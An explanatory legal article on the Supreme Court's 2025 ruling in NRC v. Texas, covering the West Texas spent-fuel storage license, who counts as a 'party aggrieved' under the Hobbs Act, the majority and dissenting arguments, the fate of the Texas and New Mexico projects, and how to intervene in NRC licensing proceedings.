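# NRC v. Texas (2025): joining a licensing proceeding before going to court, and who could contest a frontier AI license

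## The West Texas storage license and how it reached the Supreme Court

*NRC v. Texas* is a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on who may go to court over a federal nuclear license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power in the United States, had licensed a private company to store used reactor fuel in West Texas. The State of Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a business that grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, sued to cancel the license. On June 18, 2025, the Court held 6–3 that neither could sue, because the NRC had not admitted either of them as a party to its proceeding on the application.

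The justices did not decide whether the license was lawful. The dispute is relevant outside nuclear law because any legislature that creates a licensing system, whether for reactors or for the most capable AI models, has to choose who may contest a license and where.

### Spent fuel and the license to store it

A commercial reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which drives a steam turbine. After some years the fuel no longer produces power economically, and operators replace it. This spent fuel is still hot and intensely radioactive. Operators first put it in a pool of circulating water on the plant's grounds (Larson 2026, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*). Once it has cooled, most of them move it into dry casks, which need no pumps and stand on a concrete pad or in a concrete bunker.

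Congress meant this as a stopgap. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, it told the Department of Energy to find a site for a permanent underground repository, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The repository was to open by January 31, 1998, but Nevada fought the project, its funding ended, and the repository does not exist. The government had also contracted to take the utilities' fuel. According to Larson, it had paid them and other reactor owners $12.2 billion in settlements and judgments by September 30, 2025. Nuclear waste now sits at 80 sites, 26 of which have no working reactor to bring in revenue. The waste totaled more than 95,000 metric tons in July 2026, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026).

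Some companies proposed to make a business of storing the backlog. They would collect spent fuel from many plants and hold it at one site until a repository opens, which the industry calls consolidated interim storage. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, private companies generally need an NRC license to possess nuclear material. In 1980 the NRC adopted regulations for licensing spent fuel storage, either at a reactor or away from one ("off site"), for renewable terms of up to 40 years.

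### Rules, cases and two statutes

Federal agencies make most of their binding decisions through rulemaking or adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency writes a general rule, typically after publishing a draft that anyone may comment on. The 1980 storage regulations are an example. In adjudication, an agency applies existing law to a particular case, somewhat as a court would, and the people directly involved take part as parties.

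An application for an NRC license starts an adjudication. But the licensing proceeding, the agency's whole process for deciding on the application, also has a stage that resembles rulemaking. In preparing an environmental impact statement, NRC staff publish a draft and invite public comment. Texas and Fasken both commented at that stage and later argued that this had made them parties.

Two statutes govern the route from the agency to the courts. The first, the hearing provision of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2239), requires the NRC to hold a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding", and to "admit any such person as a party". Seeking and gaining party status is called intervention. The NRC's regulations also require a would-be intervenor to submit at least one acceptable contention, which is a specific and supported objection to the application.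 The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of legal and technical judges, rules on requests to intervene.

The second statute is the Hobbs Act of 1950, which sends challenges to certain agencies' final orders straight to a federal court of appeals. A final order is the decision that ends the agency's proceeding, here the grant or denial of the license. The challenger must file within 60 days and be a "party aggrieved" by the order. Four years earlier, Congress had let any "person" aggrieved sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies, and the case depended on the difference between "party" and "person."

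The majority held that Texas and Fasken lacked party status. That is separate from standing, which requires anyone who sues in federal court to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. No justice disputed that Texas and Fasken had a great deal at stake. *Holtec pulls out of New Mexico SNF interim storage project* (2025), an American Nuclear Society article, is therefore imprecise when it describes the ruling as a finding that the challengers lacked standing.

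### From application to license, 2016 to 2021

Waste Control Specialists runs a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste in Andrews County, on the Texas–New Mexico border. On April 28, 2016, it applied for a license to store spent fuel on the same property. The NRC invited hearing requests in January 2017, but the company asked for a pause that April and the agency withdrew the invitation. In March 2018, Waste Control Specialists and the nuclear supplier Orano formed a joint venture, Interim Storage Partners (ISP), to take over the project, according to EPOnline's *NRC Resumes Review of Application to Build Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage Facility* (2018). ISP revived the application in June. The majority opinion therefore dates the application to 2018 and the dissent to 2016.

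The NRC opened the case to outsiders a second time on August 29, 2018, with a Federal Register notice, *Interim Storage Partner's Waste Control Specialists Consolidated Interim Storage Facility* (2018). Anyone with a stake in the outcome had 60 days, until October 29, to petition to join. The agency warned that it would admit as parties only petitioners who offered at least one acceptable contention. It also told states that they could petition to become parties or take part as non-parties under a separate rule.

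Texas filed no petition, but Fasken and several other opponents did, and the licensing board heard two days of argument on their requests. On August 23, 2019, it admitted only one contention, an argument by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, that ISP's environmental report paid too little attention to the habitats of two lizard species, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Admits One Contention* (2019). ISP then supplied the missing information, and the board dismissed the contention as moot and closed the adjudication. The board had found none of Fasken's contentions admissible and denied its petition. The full Commission upheld the denial, as did the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, in January 2023.

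The NRC conducted its environmental review separately. After it published a draft statement in May 2020, Governor Greg Abbott wrote that an accident or terrorist attack at the site could harm the whole country. The site lies in the Permian Basin, the world's largest producing oilfield. Texas's environmental agency complained that the NRC had done too little to keep "interim" storage from becoming permanent, and Fasken warned of contamination. The final statement, published in July 2021, ran to 684 pages, 173 of them on public comments. In it, the NRC staff recommended granting the license. Texas and Fasken later argued in court mainly that the NRC had no legal power to license a private off-site facility. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, neither Texas's comments nor Fasken's petition had raised that objection.

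The NRC issued the license on September 13, 2021. For 40 years, ISP may keep as much as 5,000 metric tons of spent fuel at the site, along with 231.3 metric tons of other radioactive waste (NRC, 2021). Fasken said 5,000 tons was more than any existing site in the country held. ISP planned seven more phases that would bring the total to 40,000 metric tons. Each phase would need a license amendment and new safety and environmental reviews.

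### Through the courts, 2021 to 2025

Texas and Fasken challenged the license in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, which vacated (cancelled) it on August 25, 2023. The NRC had admitted neither challenger as a party, so the court relied on ultra vires review to hear the case. This is a narrow, judge-made way to challenge agency action wholly outside the agency's powers. The court then held that the NRC had no authority to license private storage away from a reactor. That holding contradicted *Bullcreek v. NRC*, a 2004 decision in which the D.C. Circuit had upheld the NRC's 1980 regulations.

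On March 14, 2024, the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to seven against rehearing the case. The government and ISP asked the Supreme Court to review it. In its petition, NRC (2024) argued that the ruling involved two acknowledged conflicts among the appeals courts. According to Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage* (2025), the Biden administration filed that appeal and the Trump administration continued it, while a Republican governor in Texas and a Democratic one in New Mexico led the opposition to such sites.

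The justices heard argument on March 5, 2025 and reversed the Fifth Circuit in June. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. The majority held that comments and a failed petition do not make someone a party, that Fasken could not relitigate its loss in the D.C. Circuit, and that ultra vires review was not available. It sent the cases back with instructions to deny or dismiss the challenges, which left the license in place.

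### The question the Court left open

Whether federal law allows a private company to store spent fuel away from a reactor depends on two disputed points. The first is whether the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers storage at all. The Act, as Congress passed it, did not mention spent fuel, because most people then expected the industry to reprocess and reuse it. The NRC bases its authority on its power to license "special nuclear", "source" and "byproduct" material, three categories of radioactive substance that it argues together make up spent fuel. The second point is whether Congress ruled out private off-site storage in 1982, even if the 1954 Act covers storage.

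Kavanaugh wrote that the majority "need not and does not decide" the question, but he discussed it for several pages in reply to the dissent. In his account, the NRC has read the 1954 Act to cover private off-site storage for about 50 years. It licensed one such facility, GE Morris in Illinois, in 1971, and put the practice into regulations in 1980. Congress knew about both when it passed the 1982 Act and changed neither. He also found it odd that, on the dissent's reading, the 1954 Act's ban on unlicensed possession would not cover spent fuel either, so ISP could have built its facility without the NRC's permission. These remarks are dicta, meaning that the judgment does not depend on them and they do not bind other courts.

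Gorsuch thought the law clearly did not allow the license. The 1982 Act provides for interim storage at reactor sites and at federally owned facilities, and he read that list as complete. Congress had added that "nothing" in the Act "shall be construed to encourage [or] authorize" storage at private sites away from reactors. He reasoned that the 1982 Act, as the more specific statute, would control even if the 1954 Act had once allowed more, which he doubted. The 1954 Act permits licenses for purposes such as research and medical therapy, which are active uses of the material, and storage is not among them. He thought a reactor's license had always covered keeping fuel on the reactor's own site, and that this did not mean others were free to store it elsewhere without a license. He also gave little weight to past licenses. Of the roughly ten private sites without active reactors that the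 majority counted, eight are former reactor sites, and GE Morris began as a reprocessing plant. The remaining project, licensed under the 1980 regulations, was never built.

The clause beginning "nothing" is weaker support for the dissent than it first appears, because it governs how to read the 1982 Act, and another law could still authorize what that Act does not. The majority made essentially this point. Gorsuch's better argument is about the Act's purpose. He asked why Congress would name two kinds of interim site if the NRC could already license storage wherever it thought best.

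The precedents do not settle whether the NRC can license private off-site storage. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court let California halt the construction of new nuclear plants until more storage for spent fuel became available. The Court noted that the NRC regulated such storage, and it treated nuclear waste disposal as a federal matter. Kavanaugh took this as acceptance of the NRC's authority, while Gorsuch replied that nobody in that case had challenged it. *Bullcreek* is closer, since the D.C. Circuit held that the 1982 Act had not taken away the NRC's power over private off-site storage. But according to Gorsuch, the parties had conceded that the 1954 Act granted the power in the first place. If so, *Bullcreek* is good authority that the 1982 Act left the power intact, but much weaker authority that the 1954 Act granted it. *Bullcreek* remains the law of the D.C. Circuit,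 and the Fifth Circuit's contrary judgment no longer stands. An intervenor whom the NRC admits to a future storage proceeding could raise the question again.

### What became of the two projects

The Texas facility was not built, even though ISP had a license. The Texas Tribune reported that on the day of the ruling ISP announced it would not continue developing the site "without the consent of the State of Texas". A spokesman for Abbott said the facility would violate state law, and the legislature had just sent the governor a bill restating that spent fuel may be stored only where a reactor operates. The head of the Texas Nuclear Alliance, an industry group, said the Supreme Court's decision "likely doesn't change much of anything".

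A similar project in New Mexico was cancelled. The NRC had licensed Holtec International in 2023 to build a storage facility between Carlsbad and Hobbs, on land belonging to a local body, the Eddy-Lea Energy Alliance. The planned capacity was up to 10,000 canisters. The Fifth Circuit cancelled that license too, in March 2024 according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec cancels plans for New Mexico interim storage facility*. Holtec expected to get the license back after the Supreme Court's ruling. But New Mexico had banned the storage of such waste without the state's consent in March 2023, and Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham still opposed the project. ANS reported that in August 2025 the alliance's board discussed suing the state over the ban, with Holtec paying half the legal costs. Two months later the partners cancelled their agreement. Beyond Nuclear's *Is Holtec pulling out of New Mexico?*,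 by a group that campaigned against the facility, quotes a letter in which the company blamed the state law and the administration's "continued public opposition".

Beyond Nuclear had asked the Supreme Court to hear its own challenge to the Holtec license. The justices declined in January 2026, according to ANS's *Supreme Court nixes Beyond Nuclear’s CISF challenge* (2026). Their refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so it did not settle the question of the NRC's authority.

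After the lawsuit over the Texas license failed, both states held off the projects through their own legislation and political resistance. The federal government has since turned to states that are willing to talk. By November 2026, Larson writes, the Department of Energy had signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho on "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include reprocessing and waste disposal. Most commercial spent fuel was still at the plants that had produced it.

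## Who counts as a party

Texas and Fasken had sent the NRC detailed objections to the Texas storage license, and Fasken had also petitioned to join the licensing proceeding. Whether any of this made them parties depends on how the Hobbs Act interacts with the hearing provision, which Congress passed four years later.

Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the Hobbs Act lets only a party sue, and that "party" means a party before the agency. In his view, an outsider can become a party to an NRC licensing proceeding only by asking for admission and getting it. Since the NRC had not admitted Texas or Fasken, neither could challenge the license. Justice Gorsuch accepted this reading of the Hobbs Act for the sake of argument, but disputed that admission is the only way to become a party.

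### "Party" instead of "person"

The majority inferred that Congress deliberately chose not to repeat the "person aggrieved" wording of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 in the Hobbs Act. It relied on an opinion Antonin Scalia wrote as a D.C. Circuit judge, before he joined the Supreme Court.

Judge Scalia (1983), in *Patrick W. Simmons v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, dealt with two Commission rules, one cutting the annual reports that railroads had to file and the other doing the same for trucking companies. Patrick Simmons had commented only on the railroad rule but sued over both. He argued that "party" could mean a party to the lawsuit. But everyone who sues is a party to the lawsuit, so that reading would exclude nobody. Scalia held that the word had to mean a party before the agency, and the court dismissed the challenge to the trucking rule.

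Scalia cited the House and Senate reports on the Hobbs Act, which discussed the 1946 law at some length, as evidence that Congress knew of the wider wording. According to the reports, Congress wanted appeals courts to decide these cases on the agency's existing record, without gathering evidence again. That works best when the challenger took part in the agency's proceeding. Simmons objected that the rule created a "club room" that sheltered agency decisions from challenge, and Scalia replied that it was up to Congress to judge the merits of the policy.

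By 1983 the D.C. Circuit had followed this rule for a decade. Kavanaugh cited four other federal appeals courts that agreed with it. Gorsuch said only that lower courts have "often assumed" it to be right, and he assumed it for this case. The textual argument for the rule is strong, since the alternative would give the word "party" no effect. But three justices have not endorsed the rule, and a future challenger could still ask them to reconsider it.

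### How an outsider becomes a party

The Court still had to decide how someone becomes a party before the NRC. Texas and Fasken cited dictionaries, some of which define a party as a participant. They had participated by commenting and, in Fasken's case, by trying to intervene.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority looked instead to the hearing provision, which requires the NRC to admit an affected "person" who asks for a hearing "as a party to such proceeding." Congress used "person" for someone who is still asking and "party" for someone the NRC has let in. The majority concluded that a person whom the agency fails to admit is not a party, even if the refusal was wrong, unless a court overturns it. If asking alone made someone a party, the NRC's duty to admit people would have no purpose.

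Texas had a more general argument, based on the Hobbs Act, which covers both rulemaking and adjudication and uses the same words, "party aggrieved," for both. Filing a comment is enough to make someone a party to a rulemaking, so Texas reasoned that it should be enough in a licensing case too. Kavanaugh rejected this as a "lowest common denominator" approach, which would apply the standard from the least demanding kind of proceeding to all of them. In his view, the requirements for being a party can differ between kinds of proceedings.

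Texas could have drawn some support from *Simmons* itself. Scalia had refused to read "party aggrieved" more generously for the ICC than for other agencies, and wrote that giving the same text different meanings would require the clearest evidence. But the majority's reading does not quite give the text different meanings, because "party" means a party before the agency in every case, and the agency's procedures determine who has that status. Licensing under the Atomic Energy Act has an admission stage, while a typical rulemaking does not, so commenting is the ordinary way to take part in a rulemaking.

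At oral argument, Texas also argued that the NRC had in effect offered party status to everyone it invited to comment on the draft environmental impact statement. Kavanaugh compared such a comment to an amicus brief, which an outsider files to give a court information or arguments. A court may ask for the brief and find it persuasive, but its author does not become a party and cannot appeal the judgment.

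The comparison to an amicus brief is right on the most important point, that being heard does not make someone a party, but it understates the role of the comments. The NRC had to publish the draft, accept public comments and give reasons for its conclusions, and its final statement specifically addressed the comments from Texas and Fasken. Courts do not have to respond to amicus briefs.

### Whether admission is the only way

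Gorsuch replied that the hearing provision requires the NRC to hold a hearing when an affected person asks for one, and to admit that person as a party. Congress did not add that nobody else could be a party. He also distinguished the hearing from the licensing proceeding. The NRC holds a hearing "in" a proceeding, and only if someone requests one, but the proceeding goes ahead either way, so someone could be a party to the proceeding without taking part in a hearing.

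Kavanaugh accepted Gorsuch's distinction between the hearing and the wider proceeding, but used it to support the majority's reading. The hearing provision makes an admitted person a party to "such proceeding," and both justices understood that phrase to mean the whole licensing proceeding. If Congress had written "party to such hearing," Gorsuch could have argued more easily that the other stages had their own parties. Because admission gives someone party status for the entire proceeding, the majority concluded that an outsider must also be admitted to have that status at any stage.

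That is a good answer to Gorsuch's point about the hearing, but it does not fully establish that admission is the only way to become a party. The provision does not contain the word "only." The majority also recognized the applicant as a party without requiring admission, although the sentence it relied on does not mention applicants separately. The rule that everyone else must be admitted is therefore an inference from the provision's structure.

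Congress wrote the hearing provision in 1954, before environmental impact statements existed. The duty to prepare them comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969. Congress therefore had no reason in 1954 to say whether commenting on one would make someone a party, so the provision's silence is weak evidence for either side.

On balance, the majority's inference is more natural. To become a party, a person must show an affected interest, request a hearing and be admitted. Few people would need to do this to reach a court if a letter to the agency's staff had the same effect. Gorsuch's best response was that Congress wrote the hearing provision to open NRC proceedings to the people they affect, so it would be perverse to use it to keep a neighboring landowner and the host state out of court.

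In a footnote, the majority added that Texas and Fasken would lose even if the hearing provision were not the only way to become a party. It knew of no authority for treating every interested person who comments in an agency adjudication as a party under the Hobbs Act. It also cited appeals court decisions that stopped challengers from using environmental claims to get around limits on judicial review. Gorsuch answered that those challengers had sued under a different law to avoid a special review statute, while Texas and Fasken sued under the Hobbs Act itself.

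### The environmental review as part of the licensing proceeding

Gorsuch also had to show that the comments made Texas and Fasken parties. He started with the final order, the decision to grant the license, and looked at what the NRC had done to reach it. The agency had completed a safety review, which produced a 366-page report, and an environmental review, and it had invited requests for a hearing. The agency said it could not grant the license without an environmental impact statement. It issued the license along with a finding that it had met its environmental requirements and a written record of the environmental decision, which incorporated the final impact statement by reference. Texas and Fasken had therefore taken part in producing part of the decision they were challenging.

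Gorsuch relied on the D.C. Circuit's own cases for his reading of the law. In *Simmons*, Scalia had required challengers to be parties to "any proceedings before the agency preliminary to issuance of its order." Gorsuch emphasized "any" and took it to mean that participating in one such proceeding is enough. But the phrase could equally mean that a challenger must have been a party to whatever proceedings there were. That reading fits the context better, because Scalia was explaining a restriction.

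Another part of *Simmons* is more useful to the dissent. Simmons had argued that the railroad and trucking rules were one proceeding, so his comment on the first counted for the second. Scalia disagreed because the ICC had issued separate notices, received different comments and adopted separate rules, and neither outcome depended on the other. In *Texas*, by contrast, the environmental review and the hearing process concerned a single application and ended in a single license, which the NRC could not have issued without the review.

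Gorsuch's other main authority was *Water Transport Association v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1987), Judge Robinson's decision about two rail freight contracts that the Southern Pacific Railroad had submitted to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) for approval. The railroad wanted them to take effect before the usual 30-day waiting period ended. The ICC provisionally agreed and gave objectors 15 days to protest. A trade association for shipping companies protested, and the ICC considered and rejected its objections. The court held that the protest had made the association a party, because the participation required depends on how formal the proceeding is.

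Taken alone, that principle favors Texas and Fasken, who made extensive submissions in the relatively informal environmental review. But Robinson also wrote that where intervention is a "prerequisite to participation," people who did not seek it or were denied it may not sue. Texas did not seek to intervene, and Fasken tried and failed. Gorsuch could answer that nobody needed to intervene to take part in the environmental review. The dispute then depends on whether a court looks at the licensing proceeding as a whole or at each stage separately. The words "party to such proceeding" favor the majority on that question.

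Under Gorsuch's dissent, anyone who had sent the NRC a substantial comment on the draft environmental statement could have claimed party status without meeting the requirements for intervention. Gorsuch acknowledged that commenting on such a statement may not always be enough to make someone a party. He tied his conclusion to the way the NRC organizes licensing, but it would presumably still apply to every NRC license that requires an environmental statement.

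Haemer (2025), who teaches atomic energy law, expects the dissent to have little influence. *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste* points to *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case from the same term in which the justices reduced the weight of environmental analysis in agency decisions. That is indirect support at best, because environmental analysis may carry less weight and still be a proceeding in which people take part.

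### The presumption of judicial review

When a statute is unclear, courts presume that Congress meant to let them review agency actions. Gorsuch cited the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986), which calls this a "strong presumption," and *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), under which only clear and convincing evidence can overcome it. He also cited *Kucana v. Holder* (2010) for the related rule that courts do not read a statute as letting the executive branch remove cases from the courts unless Congress clearly provided for it.

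Gorsuch thought the majority had let the NRC influence who may challenge its decisions, which follows if only the NRC can make someone a party and only parties can sue. He compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. The licensing board had found that ISP's project might affect Fasken's interests, as the hearing provision requires, but rejected Fasken because it had not met the NRC's additional requirements for contentions. Only ISP was certain to be a party, and it had no reason to contest its own license.

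Judge Edith Jones had raised a similar objection in March 2024, when the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Her concurrence in *State of Texas v. NRC* (2024) called it "paradoxical" that a statute so generous to affected persons should help an agency keep them out of court "by agency fiat."

Kavanaugh said that the charge "rings hollow" because a person the NRC refuses to admit can ask a court of appeals to review the refusal. Similarly, in ordinary lawsuits, an outsider who wants to appeal a trial court's judgment must first try to intervene. If the trial court refuses, the outsider may appeal that refusal, but can challenge the judgment itself only if the refusal is reversed. Texas never asked the NRC to admit it, although according to Haemer it would have faced a lower bar than a private company. Fasken went to the D.C. Circuit, lost, and did not take the matter further.

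Such an appeal can lead a court to cancel the agency's decision. Scalia described *S.C. Loveland Co. v. United States*, a 1976 case in which the ICC had refused to let a company intervene. The D.C. Circuit would not consider the company's objections to the ICC's order because the company was not a party. But the court found the refusal arbitrary, canceled the order and sent the case back so that the ICC could hear the company.

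The majority's reply therefore answers the claim that the NRC can choose its challengers unchecked, but it does not show that a refused petitioner gets the same review as a party. A court reviewing a refusal asks whether the agency should have admitted the petitioner, and it may never decide whether the license is lawful. Fasken's appeal in the D.C. Circuit ended without a ruling on whether the license was lawful. Gorsuch also doubted that the NRC's requirements for contentions were lawful, but Fasken had not raised that point when it appealed its exclusion.

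How much the presumption of judicial review should count depends on what one thinks is unclear. Congress plainly meant to keep some people from suing under the Hobbs Act, or it would have written "person" instead of "party," and the majority's reading still gives applicants, intervenors and refused petitioners access to the courts. The presumption adds little on those points. It is less certain that outsiders can become parties only by being admitted to the proceeding, and on that question the presumption gives Gorsuch his best argument.

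### Who qualifies in other proceedings

The applicant is a party from the start and can go to court if the agency rejects its application. To sue, a party must also be "aggrieved," which broadly means that the order has harmed it in a way the courts recognize. The shipping association in *Water Transport* had become a party by protesting, but the court dismissed its case because it was not aggrieved. Robinson held that the law on railroad contracts did not protect the association's competitive interests. Congress had let only shippers and ports contest those contracts, and it had wanted to help railroads compete.

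**Commenting on a proposed rule** normally makes someone a party. So does commenting in some other proceedings that are open to everyone, as the D.C. Circuit held in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), which Gorsuch also cited. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires consent for automated calls to mobile phones. An association of health care administrators asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to exempt certain medical calls, and Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, filed a comment in support. When the FCC granted only part of the request, Rite Aid sued, but the association did not. The court ruled against Rite Aid on the merits but accepted it as a party because the FCC had not required intervention and the company had fully presented its views, at least on issues that the association had also raised.

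Nothing in *NRC v. Texas* changes that result. The U.S. Supreme Court said that something less than intervention may be enough to make someone a party to a rulemaking. People who stay silent don't become parties, as Simmons found with the trucking rule. Commenters must also go to court within 60 days of the agency's decision, the deadline set by the Hobbs Act. The Teamsters union had commented on the trucking rule and tried to keep Simmons's lawsuit alive after his part of it failed, but Scalia dismissed the union too because it had entered the case after the deadline.

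Commenting on an environmental impact statement does not make anyone a party to an NRC licensing proceeding, whether the commenter is a state, a neighbor or an advocacy group, and however seriously the agency took the comment. Anyone who wants to preserve the right to challenge the license should also petition to intervene.

**Informal adjudications** are the hardest to classify. Some agencies decide individual cases without a hearing or any procedure for intervention, and the majority said only that something less than intervention may "perhaps" make someone a party in some of them. Under *Water Transport*, an objector qualifies as a party if the agency invites protests and considers them. The D.C. Circuit had reached a similar result in 1974 under the Natural Gas Act, which also reserves judicial review for parties. The Federal Power Commission had told companies they did not need to intervene.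 The court held that they did not have to file futile petitions and that asking the agency to reconsider was enough.

The outcome was different when an agency kept its process largely closed. In *Matson Navigation Company, Inc. v. DOT*, Judge Rao (2023) considered a program that pays shipowners to keep vessels available for military use. The Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, had let the shipping company APL replace two of its vessels in the program, and Matson, a competitor in the Pacific, objected. The agency treated such replacements as a matter between itself and the shipowner. It gave no public notice of the first replacement, and Matson learned of it only after the agency had approved it.

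Because of earlier litigation, the agency told Matson about the second replacement and gave it two weeks to comment. Matson sent 24 pages and 38 exhibits and asked to intervene, but the agency refused to let it. The D.C. Circuit held that Matson was not a party in either case. Matson had said nothing about the first vessel because it did not know about it. In the second case, the agency had refused intervention, and Matson could not present its views fully without basic information such as the ship's size, type and age.

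*Matson* lends some support to Gorsuch's worry about foxes and henhouses. The less an agency tells outsiders, the harder it is for them to make the full presentation that would qualify them as parties. But secrecy did not protect the agency from review. Since Matson could not use the Hobbs Act, the D.C. Circuit sent its claims to a district court, where it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act as a person aggrieved.

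The two D.C. Circuit decisions are compatible. In *Water Transport*, the ICC had no intervention requirement and asked for protests from anyone interested. In *Matson*, the agency made a limited exception for one company and expressly denied it a larger role. Many informal proceedings will fall between these two, and a court would have to ask how much information the agency released, whether it invited objections and whether it turned anyone away. The Supreme Court gave no test for weighing these facts.

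### Applying the ruling after June 2025

The ruling sent the Texas case back to the Fifth Circuit, which dismissed it on September 22, 2025. In that decision, *State of Texas v. NRC* (2025), the three judges maintained that they had faithfully applied their own court's precedent on ultra vires review, but wrote that the Supreme Court now required them to dismiss. They described the defect as a lack of jurisdiction, meaning that the court had no power to hear the case. A court must dismiss a case outside its jurisdiction even if the other side never objects, so a nonparty cannot sue even if the agency agrees to it.

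On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court canceled the Fifth Circuit's earlier judgment on Holtec's license for the New Mexico site and told it to reconsider in light of *NRC v. Texas*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*. On October 20 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenge by Fasken and a group of Permian Basin landowners. The judges treated the Supreme Court's decision as settling the outcome and did not discuss what the challengers had done during the NRC's proceeding on Holtec.

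The two dismissals give different grounds for the court's earlier review. In September the judges wrote that they had originally heard the Texas case under their exception for ultra vires action. In October, in the Fifth Circuit's *Fasken Land and Minerals v. NRC* (2025), a panel with two of the same judges wrote that the challengers had qualified as parties aggrieved. The difference did not affect the result, because the Supreme Court had rejected both theories.

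Both decisions concern NRC licenses for spent fuel storage, so neither applies the ruling to an agency with different procedures. The Supreme Court's reading of "party" comes from the Hobbs Act, so it also applies to other agencies whose orders fall under that Act, including the FCC, the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Maritime Commission. The requirement of successful intervention comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which does not govern those agencies. For each of them, a court has to look at the agency's own statute and procedures to see how people become parties. Where these do not provide for intervention, *Water Transport* and *Matson* are closer guides than the nuclear rule.

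## Getting admitted to the proceeding

To join an NRC licensing proceeding, an outsider files a petition to intervene, usually together with a request for a hearing. The petition has to show that the license might affect the petitioner's interests and make at least one admissible contention, which is a claim about what is wrong with the application. Both tests are set out in 10 CFR 2.309. The NRC shortened the timetable for these cases in late 2026 but kept the tests.

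### The notice and the deadline

The NRC announces each opportunity to request a hearing in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. By law, publication there counts as notice to everyone, so the deadline applies even to a landowner who never saw the announcement.

In the Texas case, petitioners had 60 days from publication of the notice. The NRC's general hearing rules, as they stood in July 2026 (eCFR, *Rules of General Applicability*), exclude the day of publication from the count and move a deadline that falls on a weekend or federal holiday to the next working day. The sixtieth day after the notice on ISP's application was a Sunday, so petitioners had until Monday, October 29, 2018.

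Petitioners must get a login credential from the NRC and file through its electronic system by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the due date. Anyone who cannot file electronically may request an exemption, but must do so with the first filing and show good cause. By signing, petitioners affirm that their statements are true to the best of their knowledge and that they are not filing to cause delay. The NRC may return a document that breaks its formatting rules, and a petitioner who files on the last day may not have time to correct it. The agency can extend a deadline for good cause, and it can arrange access to sensitive information, such as security details, for people who need it to write their petitions.

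The applicant and the NRC staff then have 25 days to answer, and the petitioner has seven days to reply. Licensing boards generally do not let petitioners use the reply to support a weak contention with new material.

A petitioner who files a contention after the deadline must show good cause. This means showing that the information behind the contention was not available before, that it differs materially from what was available, and that the petitioner acted promptly once it appeared. A petitioner cannot wait for the NRC's draft environmental impact statement to raise an environmental objection if the applicant's environmental report already reveals the problem. Anyone who thinks the case begins when the agency asks for public comments can therefore miss the deadline. The draft statement on the ISP site came out about a year and a half after petitions were due.

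### Showing an affected interest

A petition must describe the petitioner's property, financial or other interest and explain how the NRC's decision might affect that interest. Licensing boards borrow the courts' test for standing, so they look for a concrete injury that the license would cause and that a decision in the petitioner's favor could prevent. The injury must also be of a kind that the Atomic Energy Act or the environmental laws protect against, so a competitor concerned only about its profits does not qualify.

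NRC judges presume that anyone who lives, works or regularly spends time within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has an affected interest, so these people do not have to prove how radiation would reach them. Storage sites have no fixed radius. A board considers whether the facility has an obvious potential to harm people beyond its fence, and how far the harm could extend given the type and amount of material. In a 2002 case about dry storage at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, a board accepted a distance of 17 miles. Boards have generally not accepted living along a possible fuel transport route as enough by itself.

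An organization can rely on its own injury, but most advocacy groups rely on a member's. The group must name at least one member who would qualify individually and has authorized it to act for them, and the case must relate to the group's purpose. In practice, the group attaches a signed statement giving the member's address and distance from the site. Without one, even a large national group can be denied admission.

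States can establish their interest more easily than other petitioners. A state does not have to demonstrate its interest further when the proceeding concerns a reactor within its borders. This rule does not cover storage sites, but a host state's interest in one is hard to dispute. Texas would still have needed an admissible contention, because the NRC requires one from states too.

A state can instead take part as an interested government without becoming a party. It may then offer evidence and, where the parties can cross-examine witnesses, question them too, but only in a hearing on contentions that somebody else got admitted. In the ISP case, that would have limited Texas to a contention about the habitats of two lizard species, and only until the board dismissed it. Since the NRC's rule reserves this role for governments that it has not admitted as parties, the Supreme Court's reasoning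 suggests that the role would not have let Texas challenge the license in court either.

### What a contention must contain

Under 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1), a petitioner has to do six things for each contention:

1. State the specific issue of law or fact.
2. Briefly explain the basis for raising it.
3. Show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding.
4. Show that it is material to a finding the NRC must make in order to act on the application.
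5. Give the facts or expert opinions that support the petitioner's position, with references to the documents the petitioner will rely on.
6. Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by identifying the passages in the application that are wrong and explaining why. If the application leaves out something the law requires, the petitioner has to identify the gap and explain why it should be filled.

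A contention that fails on any of these points is inadmissible. The board expects evidence, or at least an expert's reasoned opinion, though it does not decide at this stage who is right. Petitioners must gather that support before they can demand any documents from the applicant.

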